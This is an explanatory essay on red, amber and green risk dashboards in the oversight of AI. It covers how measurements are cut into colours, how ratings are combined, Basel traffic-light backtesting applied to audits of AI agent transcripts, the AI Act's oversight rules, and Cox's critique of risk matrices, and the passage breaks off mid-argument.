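# Red, Amber and Green Risk Dashboards in the Oversight of AI

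## What a red, amber or green rating is and where AI overseers meet one

A red, amber or green (RAG) rating is a status that takes one of three colours, though some organisations write yellow for amber. Companies and public bodies use it to tell busy people how a project, service or risk stands. Green usually means acceptable, red unacceptable, and amber something in between. The colours form an ordinal scale, so they show that red is worse than amber but not by how much, and two systems rated amber may still differ widely.

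An overseer is a person or body that must decide whether an AI system may keep running but does not run it, such as a company board, a regulator, a senior official, or a case worker who reviews the system's answers. Most overseers never see the evidence behind the colour, so it helps to follow one system from the evidence to the rating.

Take an imaginary public body that pays benefits and has given its case workers an AI assistant. A case worker opens a claim, asks the assistant whether the claimant qualifies, reads the answer and decides. The risk is that the assistant gets the rules wrong and somebody loses money they are owed. Real systems are not far from this. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots of an assistant named GOV.UK Chat, in which more than 10,000 users asked over 26,000 questions on subjects including tax, benefits and visas, according to Government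 Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. (That assistant answers the public directly, with no case worker in between.)

### From the audit log to a coloured cell

The imaginary body logs every question and answer. Six steps lead from that log to a decision by its board: measuring, dividing into bands, combining, assigning, reading and acting.

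Experienced case workers draw 500 answers from the month's log and check each one against the benefit rules. They find that 480 are correct. Eight of the other 20 contain a claim that neither the rules nor the claimant's file supports. They also compare accuracy between groups of claimants and ask the assistant 100 questions that it should refuse to answer.

Sorting the results into three colours takes two thresholds, the values of a measurement at which the colour changes. One source of ready-made thresholds is *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a draft operating model on the site of the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO). Its parent page, *AI Technology Enablement*, carries a notice that it is an alpha version and not official GOV.UK material. The operating model sorts AI uses into four tiers by how much harm a mistake could do, and benefits triage falls in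 the second highest, R3. A service must pause if a measurement falls below the lower threshold, must fix the problem if it lands in the amber band, and may operate if it is above the green threshold. For each measurement and tier, the operating model gives only one number, a "floor", which reads most naturally as the pause threshold. The green thresholds below are therefore invented, and so are the results.

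| Measurement | Result | Pause line (CDDO, tier R3) | Green line | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96% | below 92% | 95% or more | Green |
| Largest accuracy gap between protected groups | 2 points | above 5 points | 3 points or less | Green |
| Answers with unsupported claims | 1.6% | above 2% | 1% or less | Amber |
| Correct refusals | 98% | below 95% | 97% or more | Green |

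The board paper has one cell for the assistant, so someone has to combine three greens and an amber into one colour. The rule for combining them is called the roll-up. The cell is amber if the rule takes the worst colour and green if it takes the most common one.

The colour can be computed or judged. A computed rating follows from a measurement by a fixed rule, so a spreadsheet can produce it. A judged rating is a colour that a person chooses after weighing evidence. The operating model has both kinds. The floors in the table give computed ratings, while the template for tracking evidence has a column headed "RAG" next to the owner's name and no formula for filling it. In practice the two easily mix. Suppose the roll-up gives amber, but the manager in charge of the assistant knows that the supplier shipped a fix last week. The manager enters green and explains why in a comment, but the board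 paper leaves out the comment because it doesn't fit.

The board reads a green cell in a long column of cells, and it acts by moving on to the next item.

Nobody lied, but the green cell leaves out most of the information. If case workers ask the assistant 20,000 questions a month, 1.6% comes to 320 unsupported answers, and a board member could not work that out from the cell. Whether the green is also wrong depends on the limit, which is the amount of risk the body has decided to accept. A false green is a green rating on a system whose true risk is above the limit, and a false alarm is an amber or red rating on a system whose true risk is within it. The true risk can differ from the measured rate. Eight bad answers in a random sample of 500 are compatible with an underlying rate from about 0.8% to 3.1%, so with a limit of 2% the assistant could be over it even if the checkers counted perfectly.

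### Three things a colour may state

The assistant's green described how the system was doing at the time. People also use the same colours to show how dangerous a system could be and whether staff may use it. So one system can get three different colours without anyone having made a mistake.

UK government service assessments use colours to rate a service's present condition. As the Department for Education's *Assess a service* describes, a panel rates a digital service on each of the 14 points of the government's Service Standard, and the lead assessor adds an overall colour, so these are judged ratings. The colours also have permissions attached, which the department's *Get an assessment report* sets out. Green means the service has met the standard and may go on to its next phase of development. Amber means it has not met the standard but the problems are not critical, and it may go on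 while the team works on them. Red means it stays in its current phase.

Generative AI tools go through the same process. One of them helps government communicators draft campaign ideas and communications plans. It was rated amber on 20 March 2024, at the early "alpha" stage, after a deliberately short assessment with half an hour per section (*GCS Co-Pilot alpha assessment report*). By 10 April 2025 it had been renamed and rated green for live running, according to *Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)*. The tool may well have improved in between, but the two colours alone are weak evidence of that, because the assessors were judging its readiness for a different phase each time.

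Potential danger is what the colours stand for in a scheme by Dominique Shelton Leipzig, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, who based it on early drafts of AI legislation around the world. Stackpole, in *A framework for assessing AI risk*, an article for MIT Sloan, sets it out. Red-light uses are the 15 that lawmakers wanted to prohibit, such as continuous surveillance in public spaces. Yellow-light uses are high-risk. Most types of AI fall here, with nearly 140 examples that include human resources and judging whether someone is creditworthy. Green-light uses, such as product recommendations and video games, are low-risk. Yellow in this scheme does not go away when the system performs well. A credit model that made no errors at all would still be yellow, because the colour belongs to the use. (Some developers of frontier models, Shanghai AI Laboratory among them, also place models in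 coloured zones by the danger they could pose.)

Sorting by type of use can also give unclear ratings. Shelton Leipzig's green list includes chatbots, and the benefits assistant is a chatbot, but it also helps decide who gets public money, which looks a lot like a yellow use. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples under the EU's AI Act, makes a finer distinction. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's application counts as high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision. A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the case handler reviews them.

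The *Responsible AI Worksheet*, hosted by Goldsmiths, University of London, uses the colours to show whether staff may use an AI tool. It is a template for a "risk list" of the AI tools that an organisation's staff use or want to use. Green means that all staff may use the tool within policy. Amber and red are both labelled "Under review. Not green-lit." Staff should not use an amber tool unless they are completely sure that no sensitive, confidential or personal data goes into it, and they should not use a red tool at all. The rating depends mainly on data protection law, but may also take account of cost, licensing, training and environmental impact. A tool can therefore be red without anyone having found it harmful, and a green rating means "some data privacy assurance", not that the tool's answers are right. The list is still useful because people who understand data governance read the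 supplier's terms once, so individual staff don't have to.

Under these schemes, the benefits assistant might be rated green because it worked well this month, yellow because eligibility advice is a high-risk use, and red because nobody has yet cleared the supplier's terms. A column headed "RAG" could hold any of these ratings. Amber is also ambiguous, since in a service assessment it means carry on and fix the problems, but on the risk list it means no for most purposes.

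The UK government's main guidance for AI projects, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September, does not mention red, amber or green. Neither does an earlier draft, CDDO's *Purpose of the Toolkit*. The toolkit includes an "AI Risk Monitoring Dashboard", described as giving an overall view of a system's risk profile and "the chances of different degrees of success and failure". The toolkit's workbook is a spreadsheet and may have shaded cells, as such spreadsheets often do, but the guidance attaches no meaning to any shade. Teams score each risk by likelihood and impact and compare it with a "risk appetite", the amount of risk that the organisation will accept, which the departmental board ideally signs off. A department that wants colours on its board paper has to set the thresholds and define the colours itself.

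### What the law asks of human oversight

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be kept in charge of high-risk systems. The imaginary public body's assistant would be one if the body were in a member state. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must build and supply such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. Each of these requirements applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

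They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The Article singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as the benefits assistant does. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That seems a fair worry, because a case worker with a long queue can know about automation bias and still accept the answer on the screen.

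Read literally, the warning covers the AI system's output, such as the assistant's answer about a claim. The colour on the board paper is somebody else's statement about the system. A board that trusts a green cell without question may be making a similar mistake, but this paragraph of the Article does not obviously cover that. The duty to enable understanding and monitoring is more directly relevant to colours. An overseer who has only a green cell knows neither the assistant's limitations nor what an anomaly would look like, so a colour could be part of compliance with Article 14 but is hardly sufficient by itself.

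As of December 2026, none of this is binding. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A benefits assistant that went live in December 2026 and never changed significantly could therefore run for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applied to it.

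### The case for colours

Boards need the colours because they do not have time to read the evidence on every system. An overseer with forty AI systems and one hour has 90 seconds for each, which is too little to learn much about any of them. If the colours show which six systems need attention, the overseer can spend nine minutes on each of those and use the remaining six minutes to glance down the rest of the list.

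Official advice on board reporting has rested on much the same reasoning. The Government Finance Function's *Good Practice Guide* (2021) recommended that UK public boards get risk information in summary form, with graphics, early warning indicators and a comparison against risk appetite. It also asked report writers to note clearly where an analysis rested on limited, partial or unverified data, but a coloured cell has no room for such a note. The government has since removed the guide from its *Orange Book* page as out of date, so it shows what officials advised in 2021, not current policy. A supplier of AI dashboards makes the same case for AI in *Streamlining AI Governance with Advai Insight*, arguing that a view across all of an organisation's models helps managers see where to put people and money. The company concedes that this view is only as good as the dashboard's connections to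 those models. An unconnected system shows no colour, which is arguably worse than showing red.

The argument from limited attention holds only if the colours rank the systems in roughly the right order. A false alarm on the benefits assistant wastes nine minutes of the overseer's hour. A false green is much more serious, because it leads the overseer to only glance at a system that needed closer attention.

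If everyone has agreed beforehand that red means pause, an official who sees a red rating can also act on it without having to win a debate with the team that built the system. According to CDDO's operating model, the most common failure in departments is deploying nothing, because no one is sure what "good enough" looks like, and written thresholds let a cautious department say yes as well as no. This is plausible, but it is the view of people promoting a framework, and they offer no figures for it. Under the model, a department may make a threshold stricter on its own authority but needs the AI Governance Board's approval to relax one.

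## How a measurement is cut into three colours

The US government's IT Dashboard is an example of computed ratings with public thresholds. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) launched the website in June 2009 to show how large federal technology projects were doing against their plans. Agencies submitted planned and actual costs and dates, and the website converted the percentage difference between them, called the variance, into a colour. A variance below 10% was green, from 10% up to 30% was yellow, and 30% or more was red, according to *IT Dashboard* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress.

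Suppose three projects have budgets of $10 million each and overrun by 9.9%, 10.1% and 29.9%. The first two overruns differ by $20,000 and get different colours. The third is almost $2 million larger than the second, but both are yellow. Red has no upper limit, so a project 31% over budget gets the same colour as one that has cost three times its budget.

A cut has to fall somewhere, and it does little harm if the overseer would act differently on either side of it. Hardly anyone would act differently over $20,000, though, and most people would over $2 million. (The cut also gives the manager of the project at 10.1% a good reason to find $10,001 somewhere.)

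OMB kept the thresholds fixed but changed what it measured. Until July 2010 the calculation counted only completed milestones, so a project could be very late with its current work and stay green until that work was finished. OMB then added milestones in progress, after GAO had found that the ratings relied on outdated information. A project's colour could change that month solely because of the new calculation.

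### How much information a colour carries

Information theory offers a way to count what the cut throws away. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a variance could be any whole percentage from 0 to 99, all equally likely, it would carry log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Three colours carry at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and only if each turns up a third of the time. For any other mix, the average information per rating is the entropy:

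H = −(g log₂ g + a log₂ a + r log₂ r)

Here g, a and r are the shares of green, amber and red.

The Dashboard also shows a rating based on judgement. Each agency's chief information officer (CIO) scores every major investment from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk), and the Dashboard shows 1 and 2 as red, 3 as yellow, and 4 and 5 as green. In August 2013 the CIOs of eight agencies rated 198 investments green, 41 yellow and 5 red. Those shares are 81.1%, 16.8% and 2.0%, so the entropy is 0.245 + 0.432 + 0.115, or about 0.79 bits, half the maximum for three colours. The average mix at the same agencies since 2009 had been 72% green, 22% yellow and 6% red, or about 1.07 bits, so the scale had become less informative.

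The UK's large government projects have a more even spread. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA, 2026) counted 29 green, 109 amber and 34 red projects in 2025-26. The other 17 of the 189 projects are not in these counts. The entropy is 0.433 + 0.417 + 0.462, or about 1.31 bits.

Entropy sets an upper limit on how much the colours could tell an overseer, but it doesn't measure whether they are accurate. Colours assigned at random in equal numbers would score the full 1.58 bits and be worthless. A low score isn't always bad either, since a smoke alarm is useful even though it is silent nearly all the time. An overseer with forty systems and the American mix would see about 32 greens, 7 yellows and 1 red, which is a manageable list of things to look into. With the British mix, the overseer would see 7 greens, 25 ambers and 8 reds. The reds would still be a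 good place to start, but the colours wouldn't show which of the 25 ambers to check next.

A mostly green scale cannot rank the systems rated green. An American green carried only 0.30 bits of information, because the overseer could have guessed it, while a red carried 5.6 bits. If the one system that will fail next year is among the 32 greens, the colours don't help the overseer find it. They help only if the reds and yellows mark the right systems, and GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016) found that CIOs often rated projects as less risky than the auditors did.

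In the extreme case, every rating is the same colour and the scale conveys no information. Every rating at the National Science Foundation was green from June 2009 to March 2012, according to GAO's *Information Technology Dashboard* (2012), so the entropy was zero. (The agency had only three to five major investments, and said most of them were already in routine operation.) One of them did become riskier during that time. Since the agency had no yellows or reds, the CIO's rating can only have gone from "low risk" to "moderately low risk", which are both green, so the colour did not change.

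Across the six agencies in that audit, 147 of 313 investments kept the same risk level in every rating period. Most of the agencies said this was because many of their systems were in steady use with no new development, which is plausible. But an overseer can't tell from an unchanged colour whether the system is stable or nobody has revisited the rating.

### A traffic light designed with its errors in view

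So far the measurement has been exact, but when it is estimated from a sample, like the benefits body's 500 checked answers, a system can land on the wrong side of a threshold by chance. Bank regulators faced this problem in 1996, when they allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. A bank whose model understates its risk holds less capital, so supervisors needed a way to catch bad models.

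The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) grades banks' risk models with a traffic light. Every day the model produces a loss figure that the actual loss should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a bigger loss is an "exception". Over 250 trading days, about a year, a sound model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. Zero to four exceptions in that period is green, five to nine is yellow, and ten or more is red.

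Green runs up to four because a sound model can be unlucky. If exceptions are independent of each other, the chance of exactly k of them is C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. That gives an 8.1% chance of no exceptions and a 6.7% chance of exactly five. Adding up such chances gives the error rates for any cut-off. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the current version of the text, still prints them, though it now calls the yellow zone amber. Here is what would happen with a single cut-off:

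| Supervisor rejects the model at | Sound model (1% exceptions) rejected | Model with 2% exceptions accepted | Model with 3% exceptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No row has low error rates all the way across, so the Committee rejected a single threshold. Yellow starts at five exceptions, the first count where a sound model would have that many or fewer at least 95% of the time (95.88%). Red starts at ten, where that probability reaches 99.99%. The false alarm rate for a sound model is 10.8%, not the 5% that the 95% cutoff might suggest, because a model with exactly five exceptions is already yellow.

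The Committee says that green carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model. Its own table supports this for a model with a 4% exception rate, which stays green 2.7% of the time, but the claim is generous for a model with a 2% rate, which stays green 43.9% of the time. Even small differences in the exception rate affect capital, which is based on the model's loss figures. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a model with a 1% rate produces loss figures almost 25% larger than one with a 3% rate.

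A green result normally has no consequence. A red result should automatically increase the bank's capital requirement, except in extraordinary circumstances. The supervisor presumes that a yellow result also calls for an increase, and the bank has to show that its model is sound. It must document and explain every exception because the causes vary widely in seriousness, from a fault in the model, such as dividing by 250 instead of 225, to a volatile week in the markets, which may be bad luck.

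The Committee also kept using the number behind the colour. In 1996 the capital requirement multiplied the model's figure by 3. Five exceptions added 0.40 to that multiplier, nine added 0.85, and ten or more, which was red, added 1.00. The increase for nine exceptions was more than twice the increase for five, though both were yellow, while a tenth exception added only another 0.15. Because the penalty rises in steps within yellow, the exact position of the cuts matters less than on the IT Dashboard, where the colour changes only at 10% and 30%.

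### The same test on 250 transcripts

The arithmetic works for anything that auditors can mark as a pass or a failure. Suppose the imaginary benefits body replaces its assistant with an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself. The body accepts unsafe actions, such as closing a claim without authority, in at most 1% of the agent's transcripts, the records of what it did. Auditors draw 250 transcripts at random and use the Basel zones.

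An agent exactly at the limit is falsely rated amber or red in 10.8% of audits. An agent at twice the limit is falsely rated green in 43.9% of audits, and an agent at three times the limit in about an eighth of them.

Four unsafe transcripts out of 250 is 1.6%, so the agent can be green with a measured rate well above its 1% limit. Green in this scheme means only that the auditors lack strong evidence against the agent. For a dangerous system, an overseer may well want them to show that the agent is safe before rating it green. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, auditors need 299 transcripts with no unsafe ones, so 250 are too few even if all of them are clean. An agent with a true rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, would fail this stricter test 45% of the time.

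A bigger sample helps. The Committee's rule for where yellow begins extends to any sample size, and applying it with the same 1% limit gives these results:

| Transcripts audited | Amber starts at | Agent at the limit leaves green | Agent at twice the limit stays green | Agent at three times the limit stays green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 unsafe | 7.9% | 67.7% | 42.0% |
| 250 | 5 unsafe | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
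| 500 | 9 unsafe | 6.7% | 33.1% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 15 unsafe | 8.2% | 10.3% | 0.1% |

As the audit grows, false greens fall steeply because the rule holds false alarms roughly steady and uses the extra evidence to catch bad agents. False alarms still fluctuate because the threshold has to be a whole number. An organisation could instead use the extra evidence to reduce false alarms. If it audited 1,000 transcripts and started amber at 20, the same proportion as 5 in 250, false alarms would almost disappear (0.3%), but an agent at twice the limit would still be green 46.9% of the time. A larger audit doesn't automatically reduce both errors much, so somebody has to decide which matters more.

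These figures hold only if the auditors recognise every unsafe action. If they miss one unsafe transcript in five, the agent at twice the limit looks like an agent at 1.6 times the limit, and its chance of staying green rises from 44% to 63%.

They also assume that exceptions are independent. The Committee warned that a sudden change in the markets can produce many exceptions in a short time for the same reason, and that ten of these may deserve a different response from ten unrelated ones. An AI agent could easily fail in a similar way. If it misread one rule, it might produce ten unsafe transcripts in the same week, and one correction might fix them all. A random sample from a month without the kind of claim that rule covers would miss the problem.

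### Two levels, three or five

Bank regulators have also tried a scale with only two levels. In 2016 the Basel Committee introduced a second test, which checks whether a trading desk's risk model produces about the same daily profits and losses as the bank's main pricing systems. A desk that failed had to stop using its own model to calculate capital requirements and switch to a standard formula. The Committee's consultation paper *Revisions to the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2018) acknowledged that an immediate switch could make capital requirements very volatile, and proposed an amber zone where a desk keeps its model but pays a surcharge. Its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) confirmed the change as a way to reduce "cliff effects".

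Until April 2021, reviewers of major UK government projects could choose from five ratings: red, amber/red, amber, amber/green and green. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority (IPA), NISTA's predecessor, then dropped the two mixed ratings. According to the IPA's *Annual Report on Major Projects 2021 to 22* (2022), this sharpened the focus and impact of reviews. The IPA's guidance note for reviewers, *Stage Gate Assessments*, lists further advantages, including clarity about a project's condition, better decisions and a clear distinction between ratings. Each red rating now also leads automatically to a follow-up review about 12 weeks later.

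That automatic follow-up is probably the best argument for the change. A consequence needs a definite trigger, and people can argue about whether "amber/red" counts. In the first year, reviewers gave 30 reds to 28 projects. Nineteen of the projects had their follow-up within the year, and 17 of those improved to amber or green. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for three levels in particular. Projects rated at their worst moment tend to look better at the next review anyway, and the authority could have attached the same follow-up to the red on a five-level scale.

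The argument against three colours is that most projects ended up amber. Of the 202 reviews that year, 148 (73%) were amber, 30 red and 14 green, with the rest classified or rated in other ways. The entropy of those colours is about 0.98 bits, compared with a maximum of 2.32 for five levels. The portfolio was 72% amber in March 2022. The change also meant that ratings could no longer be compared with those from earlier years. The portfolio's 27 red projects were the most in a decade, but the authority attributed this mostly to the new scale. It saw the extra reds as a benefit because they made the projects in most trouble easier to find.

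Some of the lost detail has come back in other forms. Under the guidance note, reviewers must choose a single colour and explain their reasoning in the executive summary, especially when a project is finely balanced between two ratings. NISTA is also introducing an "Early Warning System" that uses data to flag projects at risk of turning red. The old amber/red rating served much the same purpose but relied on a reviewer's judgement.

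Australia has kept five levels for government digital projects, which its Digital Transformation Agency describes in *What are Delivery Confidence Assessment (DCA) ratings and how are they used?* At the top level, success is "highly likely". At the second it is "probable", but the project needs constant attention. At the third it is "feasible", with significant issues that managers can still resolve. At the fourth, the project needs urgent action and may need changes to its budget, schedule, scope or benefits. At the bottom level, it cannot succeed without such changes.

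The line between the two lowest levels is useful because a minister needs to know whether a project can still be rescued within its budget. It is much less certain that two reviewers would agree on whether to choose "probable" or "feasible", and if they wouldn't, the extra level adds noise. Extra levels can also add noise to computed ratings. If an agent's true rate of unsafe transcripts is 2%, about 93% of audits of 250 transcripts will find between two and nine unsafe ones, so five narrow bands within that range would mostly sort agents by luck. More levels make sense when the measurement is precise enough to separate them and the overseer would act differently at each one. Three levels can therefore suit a small audit but discard useful detail from a large one.

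### Flicker near a threshold

If auditors draw a fresh sample every month, a system near a threshold will change colour even when its behaviour stays the same. An agent exactly at the 1% limit has a 75% chance of spending at least one month of the year outside green. An agent at twice the limit moves into or out of green in about half of all months. An overseer who sees the colour switch back and forth may look for causes that don't exist or learn to ignore the colour.

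Overlapping samples are one remedy. Basel supervisors count exceptions every quarter over the latest twelve months, so each count shares three quarters of its data with the one before. This makes the count slow to respond to change. Exceptions from a bad week stay in it for a year, and the count for a model that has just gone wrong still includes its earlier good months.

Another remedy is to set one threshold for leaving a colour and a stricter one for returning. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* does this in its test for trading desks. One of the test's two measures is the correlation between the profits and losses from the risk model and those from the bank's pricing systems. A desk needs a correlation above 0.80 for green, and below 0.70 it is red and loses the use of its model. To get the model back, the desk must reach green, not just amber, and must have met the limits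 on exceptions over the past 12 months. A desk whose correlation moves back and forth between 0.69 and 0.71 therefore loses its model once rather than repeatedly.

For the AI agent, the body could remove green at five unsafe transcripts and restore it only at two or fewer. With fresh monthly samples of 250, an agent at twice the limit would then be green in about 18% of months, down from 44%, and would change colour in about one month in five. However, an agent exactly at the limit would be out of green in 17% of months, up from 11%. The change looks worthwhile if a false green does much more harm than a false alarm.

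The drawback is that the colour now depends on the past as well as on the latest measurement. Two desks with a correlation of 0.75 can have different permissions because one fell below 0.70 last year. An agent with three unsafe transcripts this month may be green or amber, depending on its earlier months.

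## How many ratings are combined into one colour

The two simplest rules for combining ratings are to average the colours and to take the worst one. The benefits assistant has three greens and an amber, so its combined rating is green if the colours are averaged and amber if the worst one is used.

### Averages and weights

To average colours, an organisation turns them into numbers, say 1 for green, 2 for amber and 3 for red. The cell then gets the colour nearest to the average, so anything below 1.5 is green. Nine greens and one red average 1.2, so the cell is green. It is still green with eight greens and two reds, which average 1.4. Ten ambers average 2.0, and so do five greens and five reds. Both cells are therefore amber, although a system with five reds has failed outright in five places.

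Averaging also assumes distances between the colours, which an ordinal scale doesn't have. Scoring red as 3 is arbitrary, and if it were 10, nine greens and a red would average 1.9 and the cell would be amber. The result also depends on the number of indicators. With red at 3, one red and three greens average 1.5, which is amber, but adding a fifth indicator that is always green lowers the average to 1.4 and turns the cell green, even though the system hasn't changed.

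Weights let some ratings count for more than others. GAO used them in its own assessments of 95 federal IT projects for its 2016 audit. It weighted each project's risks by their probability and impact, averaged them, and matched the result to a colour. The weights are hard to choose. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post on project management, gives the example of a hypothetical firm that scores risks from 1 to 5 and gives financial risk a weight of 0.6, technical risk 0.3 and organisational risk 0.1, possibly because the project's sponsor is the chief financial officer. A project that scores 1 on finance and 5 on the other two gets 2.6 overall, below the middle of the scale. If the head of engineering were the sponsor and swapped the first two weights, the same project would get 3.8.

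Averaging ratings makes sense when a good result in one area offsets a bad one in another, as when savings on one project pay for a second project's overrun. But an AI assistant's correct answers about tax do not reduce the harm to a claimant whose medical file it has leaked.

### Taking the worst colour

A worst-of rule can't hide a red, but it produces many false alarms. Suppose a system is sound and has twenty independent indicators, each of which wrongly shows amber or red 5% of the time. The chance that all twenty are green is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the overall rating is wrongly amber or red 64% of the time. A board that met monthly would see a false alarm at nearly eight meetings a year on average.

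The body could require more evidence before each indicator turns amber. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, each of the twenty indicators can give a false alarm only about 0.26% of the time. In the audit of 250 transcripts with a 1% limit, amber would have to start at nine unsafe transcripts instead of five. An agent whose unsafe rate is twice the limit would then stay green on that indicator 93% of the time, up from 44%.

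Another option is to change the combined colour only when several indicators are off green at once. With twenty indicators that each have a 5% chance of being off green, two or more are off green 26% of the time and three or more 7.5% of the time. This rule works if real trouble tends to appear in several indicators at once, but it will miss trouble that appears in only one, such as the rate of leaked files.

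All these figures assume that the indicators are independent. If the twenty indicators always failed together, the false alarm rate would be 5%, not 64%. Real indicators usually share some causes, so 64% is better treated as an illustration of how long lists of indicators can raise the false alarm rate than as a forecast.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a recent test of language models, shows how much clustering matters. Its 544 questions are ones most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and they come in groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models tried each question six times. From these, the researchers estimated how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all of sixteen tries, four at each variant. The second estimate follows a worst-of rule, since one wrong answer fails the whole group.

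Here are the five most consistent models, with colours from the lines that the benefits body used for correct answers (green from 95%, red below 92%):

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (green) | 92.4% (amber) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% (green) | 86.9% (red) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% (green) | 85.8% (red) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% (green) | 83.4% (red) |
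| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% (green) | 80.5% (red) |

All five are green on the first measure, but none is green on the second, where they average 85.8%. All five score 100% on a third measure, whether at least one of the sixteen tries succeeds. The ranking can also change between measures. GPT-6.1 Sol is slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on single tries (96.1%) and slightly behind it on consistency (79.1%).

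If Gemini 4 Carbon's mistakes were independent, it would get all sixteen right 0.956¹⁶, or 49%, of the time. It gets all sixteen right 80.5% of the time because its mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

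The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these percentages don't estimate error rates in ordinary use. Which measure to use depends on the purpose. A body that wants to know how many wrong answers to expect among 20,000 needs the single-try figure. The consistency figure is more relevant for an agent that has to get sixteen steps right in a row.

### Totals with overrides

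Some schemes add up scores but let certain failures overrule the total. Ivey Business School's *Governance Readiness Diagnostic* asks managers to score an AI project from 0 to 1 on reversibility, stewardship and criticality. It compares the first two to a car's brakes and its driver, and the third is how high the stakes are. The total is

R + S + (1 − C)

which runs from 0 to 3. Below 1.0 is red, from 1.0 to 1.9 is yellow, and 2.0 or more is green.

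Two rules override the total. A project is red if reversibility and stewardship are both 0.4 or less, and it can be green only if both are at least 0.6. For example, a project with full reversibility, low stakes (0.1) and stewardship of 0.5 has a total of 2.4, well into green, but the second rule downgrades it because its stewardship is below 0.6.

The overrides fix the worst fault of an average, which is that low criticality could make up for a project being irreversible and having nobody in charge. They also produce some odd results. A project with no criticality and 0.4 on the other two scores has a total of 1.8 and is red, while one with the highest possible criticality and 0.5 on the other two has a total of 1.0 and is yellow. Most overseers would probably worry more about the second. The red override also requires both scores to be low, so a fully reversible project with nobody in charge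 isn't automatically red, though it can't be green.

### Multiplying likelihood by impact

A risk matrix combines just two ratings, how likely something is and how bad it would be. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* asks teams to score each from 1 to 5 and multiply them. These are its bands for likelihood and for financial loss:

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | under £10,000 |
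| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | over 80% | over £1 million |

A 4% chance of losing £5 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a 21% chance of losing £60,000 scores 3 × 3 = 9. The expected loss (probability times amount) is £200,000 for the first risk and £12,600 for the second, so the risk with the lower score has an expected loss about sixteen times larger. A department that added its own colours and started amber at 6 would rate the first risk green and the second amber.

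Multiplying the scores is part of the problem. Each step up the loss scale is a four- or fivefold increase, so the scores behave roughly like logarithms, which are added when the underlying quantities are multiplied. Adding the scores gives 6 for both risks, so they tie instead of being ranked in the wrong order. Multiplying also means that a risk with a likelihood below 5% cannot score more than 5 out of 25, however large the loss, which is a drawback for AI systems whose worst failures are rare.

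Many risks have more than one outcome. The toolkit lets teams either weight the outcomes or use the highest impact score, so two teams could follow the guidance and still score the same risk differently. Suppose a fault in the benefits assistant has a likelihood score of 3, and would cost £40,000 (impact 2) and increase complaints by more than 8% (impact 5). The risk scores 10.5 with equal weights and 15 with the highest impact.

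### What Cox showed about risk matrices

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox asked when a matrix's colours agree with the underlying numbers. He noted that matrices were widely used, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's argument for non-specialists. In the argument, probability and impact each range from 0 to 1, and risk is their product.

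Cox's first condition, weak consistency, requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green one.

A red cell can't share an edge with a green cell. If the cells are side by side, two points just either side of the shared edge have almost the same impact. A green point near the top of the edge, where the probability is high, is then a larger risk than a red point near the bottom, where the probability is low. This breaks the condition. If one cell is above the other, the same argument works with impact and probability swapped.

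The bottom row and the left-hand column also can't contain a red cell. Each cell in the bottom row contains points with a probability close to zero, so the risk at those points is close to zero and lower than at some points in the green corner cell.

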